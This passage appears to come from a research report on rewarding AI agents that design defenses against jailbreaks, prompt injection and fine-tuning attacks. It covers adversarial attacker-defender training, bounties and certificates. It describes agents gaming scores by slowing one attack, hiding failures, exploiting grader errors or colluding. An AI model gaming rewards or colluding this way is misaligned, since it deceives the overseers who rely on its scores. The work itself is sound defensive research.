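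An undefended Phi-3 model scored highest of the eleven models, at 0.358. TAR, the defense trained against simulated fine-tuning, scored lowest, at 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its safety averaged 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers at all. Its low average capability, 0.144, also suggests this. A reward for safety alone would have ranked this model near the top, but multiplying safety by capability prevented that.

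Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the small differences between scores mean less. A model with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during safety training, scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama model scored 0.316, a gap well within the noise. The score also doesn't subtract what an undefended version of the same model would get, so an agent rewarded by it could gain by starting from a model that knew little biology.

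#### Slowing one attack

Every attack in *TAMPERTEST*'s main comparison uses the same learning rate, batch size and optimizer, with different training data. A defense could earn a high score just by slowing training under those settings. For example, Rosati and colleagues' rescaling of the weights left a model's answers unchanged, but a reward based on the number of updates would have rated the model 80% more resistant.

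Dahlgren and Muhamed report that their scores stay stable when they vary the attack's settings, which suggests that the models they tested don't depend much on the exact settings. But nobody had built those models to maximise this score. An agent that tried thousands of changes and kept whatever raised the score would be much more likely to find one that works only against the standard settings.

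The remedy is to measure the cheapest break over many attacks and settings:

$$B^{*}(d)=\min_{a\in A}B_a(d)$$

A defense then gains nothing by slowing one attack if another still works quickly. A tester may not run the attack that needs the least effort, so the measured effort to break a defense is an upper limit on the true minimum, just as a measured ASR is a lower limit. The checks on planted weaknesses and doubled budgets are needed here too, since an attack that never succeeds would otherwise make the effort look infinite.

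Searching this widely takes a lot of compute. The search in *TamperBench* takes 360 runs per model. If each run took half an hour on one processor, testing a single defense would take 180 hours, and testing 150 defenses, about as many as Chen and colleagues' agents proposed for each behaviour, would take 27,000. The environment can avoid most of this by first running attacks that need little compute. Once any attack reaches an ASR of 95%, 1 − ASR can't exceed 0.05, and a break found with little compute likewise limits the graded reward, so the environment can stop testing that defense. It then runs the larger searches on the defenses that still look good, including any that stopped the first attacks without being robust.

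## Rewarding a defense through a separate attacker, later re-testing or proof

An environment's attacks come from ideas its builders already had, however well it checks them. A reward can instead depend on an attacker who benefits from finding new attacks. This could be a second AI agent that gains whatever reward the defending agent loses, or people who collect a bounty, perhaps months later. A mathematical proof needs no attacker, but it applies only to the cases it was written to cover.

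### Paying a second agent to break the defense

Let d be a defense and a an attack. A referee sets v(a) to 1 if the attack stayed within the threat model and to 0 if it did not. The two agents then earn

$$R_{\text{att}}=v(a)\,\mathrm{ASR}(d,a),\qquad R_{\text{def}}=1-R_{\text{att}}$$

except that a defense below the minimum usefulness U<sub>min</sub> earns nothing. The defender moves first. The attacker then studies the finished defense and picks the best attack it can find within a budget B, so the defender should look for

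$$d^{*}=\arg\min_{d:\;U(d)\ge U_{\min}}\;\max_{a\in A_B}\;v(a)\,\mathrm{ASR}(d,a)$$

where A<sub>B</sub> is the set of attacks that the budget allows.

The order of moves can decide the result. Suppose one filter stops only attack 1 and another stops only attack 2. If the attacker chooses first, the defender picks the matching filter and the attack always fails. If the defender chooses first, the attacker uses whichever attack the filter lets through and always succeeds. Real attackers can study a defense after its release, so the reward should let the attacker choose last.

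A separate attacker gains by finding failures that the defending agent has hidden, an incentive nobody had under the simple formula 1 − ASR (attack success rate). This catches only the failures that the attacker is skilled enough to find, so the attacker should have to pass the same planted-weakness and budget checks as a prepared attack.

The attacker should also see the defense's code. Otherwise the defender could earn a reward for a weak design that is hard to guess. Nasr and colleagues' search, for example, beat MELON more often once it was given MELON's description and code. The environment should give no reward for a defense that the attacker can't get running. The defender may still keep secret a key or random numbers newly generated for each run.

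#### How much to let the attacker spend

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues adversarially trained language models of many sizes to classify text, for example as spam or not, and measured how much computation an attack then needed to succeed 2% of the time. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled its training computation, the attacker could maintain that success rate with less than double the computation. The attacker therefore gains if both sides double. This advantage was smaller against larger models, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually reverse.

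If the computation an attacker needs grows as the defender's computation raised to the power s, their result means s is below 1. For example, if s were 0.5, a defender who used four times as much computation would force the attacker to use only twice as much. The result doesn't give a ratio of attack to defense computation for other settings, because they counted attack computation per example and defense computation for the whole training run.

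The right budget also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The larger models took 20 times as much computation to break with GCG, but only 2.8 times as much with another jailbreak method. Attack success rates were similar across sizes.

A reasonable rule is to start by giving the attacker as much computation as the defending agent spent designing and training the defense. The environment then doubles the attacker's computation until the attacker's success rate stops rising or the computation reaches the limit in the threat model. It should publish the final ratio of attacker to defender computation with the score.

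### Training attackers and defenders against each other

Several groups have already built contests of this kind, but the players are models that write prompts, answers or code changes, not research agents that design whole defenses.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model play both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrote a harmful or harmless request to mislead the defender, which then answered. A judge model scored the exchange, and the core of the game was zero-sum, so one side's gain was the other's loss.

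Liu and colleagues also proved that the defender's response to any prompt is safe if the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. The judge's score runs from −1 to 1, a plain refusal earns the defender 0, and any score of at least 0 counts as safe. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If any prompt brought the defender a score below that average, the attacker would switch to it, so no prompt can bring a score below 0.

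The guarantee holds only if training reaches the equilibrium, and "safe" means rated safe by the judge. Three Qwen models trained in a one-turn game were still far from secure against X-Teaming, in which an attacking agent plans a conversation over several turns. X-Teaming succeeded 76% to 88% of the time against the original models and 62% to 80% of the time after training.

#### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

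Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained separate attacker and defender models at the same time. When they stopped the attacker from improving, attack success was 16.6% instead of 8.5% on one set of jailbreaks, but almost the same on another (5.1% instead of 4.7%).

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit in code security. Its attacker makes a requested change to a real program and hides a known kind of weakness in that change. The attacker is rewarded only if the change builds, passes the program's tests, does the requested job and allows a real exploit to run in an isolated container. The defender reviews the change. Defenders trained this way were right 64.8% of the time on four unfamiliar applications, where guessing would score 50%. Training against a frozen attacker gave 60.8%, and ordinary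 training on security examples gave 59.3%.

The defender's training score is hard to interpret when the attacker also changes during training. Pahwa and colleagues warn that the defender's reward keeps rising when the attacker stops improving, so a rising reward isn't enough to tell progress from a stalled attacker. They instead measured progress against outside attackers and earlier versions of the attacker. A research environment could do the same by keeping every successful attacker and testing each new defense against all of them.

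A single pair of players also tends to settle on one strategy. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When both sides learned, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. Pahwa and colleagues kept four attackers and four defenders and regularly replaced the weakest. When applied to jailbreaks, the same method produced a filter that cut attack success on a standard set of prompts from 36.0% to 4.6%. A single pair produced a filter that cut it to 8.2%.

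#### GPT-Red

The largest published contest took place at OpenAI. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker with about as much computation as the company spends on reinforcement learning for one of its production models. Each round of their training method works as follows:

1. The environment picks a task, a defending model, a harmful goal and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text.
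2. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, reads the responses and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks give the attacker zero if the attack breaks the rules.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. It earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the task, while the attacker earns one for reaching its goal.
5. Training updates both models.

In early trials with one defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses. On scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition in late 2025, the finished attacker succeeded considerably more often than the human participants. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that it would not try.

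OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked that model in the competition scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. This is real progress over earlier models, but GPT-5.6 had been trained against the same attacker that tested it. On attacks and scenarios that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of training, including the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6's resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The competition's human attacks all failed against it once the researchers had corrected one grading error, but people had written those attacks for older models.

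#### Attacks that were not part of the game

A more demanding test uses an attacker that took no part in the training. Paulus and colleagues limited their game to readable text, because a separate filter can look for unnatural text. Their Qwen defender allowed only 4.7% of a fixed set of jailbreaks and 7.2% of an adaptive attack in which a model rewrites its own prompts. Against GCG, whose suffixes look like gibberish, the rate was 25.3%. The Qwen model from Liu and colleagues did slightly better against GCG, at 23.4%, although it had done much worse against readable attacks. An environment that used only the attacker from Paulus and colleagues would have given their defender too high a score.

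*CoDeL* (2026) describes a prompt-injection defense trained in an evolving contest with an attacker, then tested without further training on two outside attackers, AutoDojo and ASPI, that adapt to the defense. AutoDojo succeeded 8.1% of the time against this defense and 18.9% against MetaSecAlign, the best rival defense. ASPI succeeded 12.4% and 17.5% of the time, respectively. These results are more convincing than a win against the attacker used in training, though AutoDojo was built to represent an attacker with few resources.

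### One search system on both sides at Google

Google has used the same system to improve a defense and the attacks on it, but in separate projects. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These small classifiers read activations that Gemini already computes, so running them adds very little computation. The findings helped Google put such probes into its products.

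The search system was AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far and an automatic test scores the results. For the defense, it started from a known type of probe and tried about 2,500 designs. For the attack, it improved the instructions for a model that disguises harmful requests as stories, and the share of single attempts that succeeded rose from 20% to 26%. An attempt succeeded if it got past the monitor and drew an answer at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training.

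The probe search did not score its designs on jailbreaks, which affected the final results. The table gives the share of harmful requests each probe missed.

| Harmful requests | Starting design | Evolved design |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden in very long inputs | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| Disguised as stories | 43.4% | 27.6% |
| Altered with known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 11.3% |

The search had scored designs on long inputs, where the evolved probe improved greatly. The probe got worse on known jailbreaks, and its score would not have penalized that. The two projects could be joined by running the attack search against promising probes and counting successful attacks in each probe's score. Attacking all 2,500 designs would take a lot of computing, so the attacker could concentrate on the leading ones.

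Kramár and colleagues also tried an attacker that could learn from its failures over ten turns. It did no better than ten independent repetitions of its first turn. Surviving that attacker would be weak evidence for a defense, because feedback wasn't helping the attacker. In a similar comparison, Wallace and colleagues found that successive attempts did better than the same number of independent ones. This comparison is a simple way to check whether an attacker meant to be adaptive benefits from feedback.

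### How the contest can go wrong

#### Copies of the same model

An attacker may miss the same flaws as the defender if both are copies of one model or come from the same model family. Pahwa and colleagues make this point about code, where the weaknesses a model introduces are the ones a reviewer from the same family is least able to catch. GPT-Red may have this problem, since OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5 and used it to train and test GPT-5.6.

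An attacker can also attack weakly without planning to. Paulus and colleagues kept the two models' weights separate partly because safety training in a shared model can teach the attacker to refuse to attack. The ordinary Llama 3.1 model did refuse, so they used a version with its refusals removed. In an automated environment, every defense would get a perfect score against an attacker that refuses.

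Whether the attacker and defender deliberately collude depends partly on how they are rewarded. With the formula above, their rewards add up to 1 for any defense that is useful enough, so they can't both gain by cooperating on it. A bonus for each newly discovered flaw would let both gain, because the defender could leave an easy flaw for the attacker to find and then earn credit for repairing it. Agents trained to cooperate might go easy on each other even without such a bonus. The environment should therefore give them no way to exchange messages and should include attackers from other developers. Jain and colleagues showed that using several attacker models also uncovers more attacks.

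#### Fooling the judge

An attacker earns the same reward for a real break and for a grading error. For example, in one of OpenAI's environments, the defender was told never to output Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader recorded a violation. In early runs at Google, AlphaEvolve wrote prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring program counted each missing answer as a success.

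In one run by Paulus and colleagues, the judge scored each answer separately instead of choosing the better of two. The training curves looked better, but attack success on a separate set of jailbreaks was 30.8% instead of 8.5%. They also avoided a strictly zero-sum game, in which the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. For the same reason, the attack success rate in R<sub>att</sub> should count only the harm named in the threat model.

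Running the attack is the best check where the threat allows it. Pahwa and colleagues compared the results of running real exploits with verdicts based only on reading the code. The verdicts wrongly flagged 18.3% of the changes that no exploit could trigger and missed 4.6% of the changes that an exploit could trigger. Jailbreaks have no equivalent test, so people still need to read a sample of the successes.

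#### Leaving the threat model

The referee must stop the attacker from winning with powers a real attacker wouldn't have. OpenAI's environments let the attacker change only a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, and the environment itself puts the attack in place. In the jailbreak tasks, the checks also reject a prompt that already contains the harmful material and only asks for a translation, since the answer would give the user no new information.

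A referee can be too strict as well as too lenient. If it rejects a genuine break, the defender is rewarded despite a flaw that everyone has now seen. The defending agent would also benefit from a narrow threat model, so it should not influence the rules or how the referee applies them.

#### Attacks that work elsewhere

A contest that works also produces attacks that other people could misuse. Paulus and colleagues' attacker, which they describe as a tool for probing arbitrary models, succeeded on 55.6% of harmful requests against the original Qwen model when given ten attempts at each. They recommend keeping such attackers and their prompts in controlled settings. Panfilov and colleagues released all the attack algorithms that their agents discovered. Others can use these algorithms to test defenses, but anyone can also use them to attack a model with public weights.

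Pahwa and colleagues reduced the risk by training their attacker only to conceal known kinds of weakness, at places the researchers chose in their own copies of applications. This limit also means the attacker can't reveal a kind of weakness that nobody has thought of. For most defenses, the designers of an environment would have to accept some danger, store successful attacks securely, and send the defender no more detail than it needs for a repair.

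### Bounties and payment held back

People can search for attacks that no training partner would try. Anthropic, for example, ran a private programme to test its constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for one, and nobody succeeded.

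That version refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised it and opened a public demonstration with eight questions in February 2025. Within about a week, four of the 339 participants had gotten answers to all eight, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000. The result shows that two months without a winner on the first version were little evidence of how well the revised one would hold up. Because the system had changed, it doesn't show that the first group missed something.

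A developer could link a defense's reward to later results of this kind by holding part of it back. If the total is 1, the developer pays a share u at once and the rest only if the defense survives. With a probability s of surviving, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=u+(1-u)\,s$$

Suppose an agent can spend a month on one solid defense with a 70% chance of surviving a year, or on four flimsy ones with a 5% chance each. If the developer pays 40% of the reward at once and the rest only if the defense survives, the solid defense earns an average of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82 of a full reward. Each flimsy one earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43, so four earn 1.72, and the agent does better by producing flimsy defenses. If the developer pays only 10% at once, the solid defense earns 0.73 and the four flimsy ones earn 0.58 in total. In this example, the solid defense pays better only if the immediate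 share is below about 14%.

The calculation assumes that somebody tests every defense. If strong attackers test only one in ten, a weak defense that they would break 95% of the time has a 1 − 0.1 × 0.95, or about 90%, chance of surviving. A better one that they would break 30% of the time has a 97% chance. The withheld payment then goes mostly to defenses that strong attackers never tested, so the developer has to pay for attacks as well.

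The prize must also be worth the attackers' time. To someone with a 2% chance of winning, a $15,000 bounty is worth $300 on average. A defense with a strong reputation may put skilled people off, and an unclaimed bounty may mean that few of them tried. A programme should therefore report how many people took part and for how long, as Anthropic did, and pay something for serious attempts that fail.

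#### Why long delays suit agents badly

A human researcher can remember a defense for a year and will care if somebody breaks it, but an agent in training needs a score soon after each attempt, so that the next update can make successful behaviour more likely. If the score came a year later, the developer would probably have replaced the model, and an update based on the old model's decisions might not suit the new one. It would also be hard to tell which of the agent's many decisions had caused the defense to fail.

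Short delays are more practical. An environment could hold back part of the reward for a few days while new attacking agents try the defense. Human attackers take longer, so the developer could use their results to correct the environment rather than to reward the agent. If bounty hunters break 30% of the defenses that received high scores, the developer knows that the automated attacks are too weak and can add the attacks that worked. The developer would then need to recalculate old scores, or the agent would keep learning from rewards the developer knows to be wrong.

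### Proof instead of attack

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack of a stated kind can succeed. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put on a firm footing in 2019, gives one for almost any image classifier. It adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose that the noise in each pixel value has standard deviation σ and that the winning label has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half. Then no change to the picture smaller than

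$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the returned label. R is the certified radius. It measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

This needs no attack because it relies on the noise and not on the classifier's gradients. If an attacker shifts the picture slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it and still overlaps heavily with the old cloud. A shift of size r can lower the winning label's probability at most to

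$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves it at 75% or more, and it can't fall to 50% until the shift reaches 0.64. That limit applies to every classifier, including one with broken gradients, so an agent can't raise its certificate by making attacks fail.

An agent can raise the certificate in other ways. A classifier that calls everything a cat has a perfect guarantee, so the reward should count only pictures that the classifier also labels correctly. The tester estimates p by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 0.1%, an agent that repeats the test 1,000 times on a picture that doesn't deserve a certificate could have up to a 63% chance of getting one. The environment should therefore run the sampling itself and keep the first result.

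#### What certificates leave out

A radius of 0.64 is small compared with the usual limit for CIFAR-10, which lets an attacker change each of a picture's 3,072 values by 8 levels out of 256, for a total distance of up to about 1.7. The certificate therefore covers only some of the changes within that limit. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of pictures against changes of up to 0.5. A rotation or a different camera angle can change a picture's values by much more than that without changing what it shows.

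For language models, even describing the permitted changes is difficult. Erase-and-check, a method Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, deals with added suffixes. To guard against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, a filter checks the full prompt and each version with the last 1 to 20 tokens removed. It rejects the prompt if any version looks harmful. One of those versions must be the original request without its suffix, so the filter catches the attack whenever it would have caught the request alone. This guarantee covers every suffix of up to 20 tokens, including those that no search has found, but it doesn't cover reworded requests. Checking 21 versions also gives the filter more chances to reject a harmless prompt.

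Like CaMeL, recent work on agents proves properties of the system around a model, not of the model itself. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives every input a trust level based on its source. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Anything derived from several inputs takes the lowest of their levels, and ordinary code allows an action only if the inputs that control it rank high enough. Because there are finitely many levels, Shkolnikov could check every combination and prove that untrusted text can't authorise an action or change which operation the system carries out.

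The proof doesn't cover what the model writes. Before the model answers, the system strips commands from less trusted text and labels each passage with its trust level. On held-out test cases, these steps raised the share of injections that failed to influence the answer from 27% to 94%. Under adaptive attack the share was 87%, and a stronger attack could lower it. The proof also assumes that the operator labels every source correctly and that nobody has tampered with the code that enforces the rules.

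An agent rewarded for proofs would have an incentive to look for weaknesses in those assumptions, or to choose a property that is easy to prove but of little use. For example, a system that never acts satisfies Shkolnikov's guarantee. The environment's designers therefore have to set the property, the list of trusted parts and the minimum usefulness before the agent starts.

### Cost, delay and gaps

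| Source of the reward | Cost | Delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attacking agent | From a few dollars for an existing agent to a very large training run | Hours to days | Attacks that the agent can't think of, shared blind spots and errors by the judge |
| Bounty with payment held back | Prizes, staff and people to check claims | Weeks to years | Flaws that nobody looked for or that finders kept to themselves |
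| Proof | Many extra model runs, or a more restricted system | None once the proof is complete | Everything outside the stated property and assumptions |

Only the attacking agent is fast and general enough to score most of a research agent's work. A proof should count for more wherever one exists, because no later attack can overturn it while its assumptions hold. For an assistant that reads web pages, a proof could cover which actions a page may trigger, while an attacking agent tests what a page can make the assistant write. A few bounty rounds a year would show whether the attacking agent still finds the attacks that people find.
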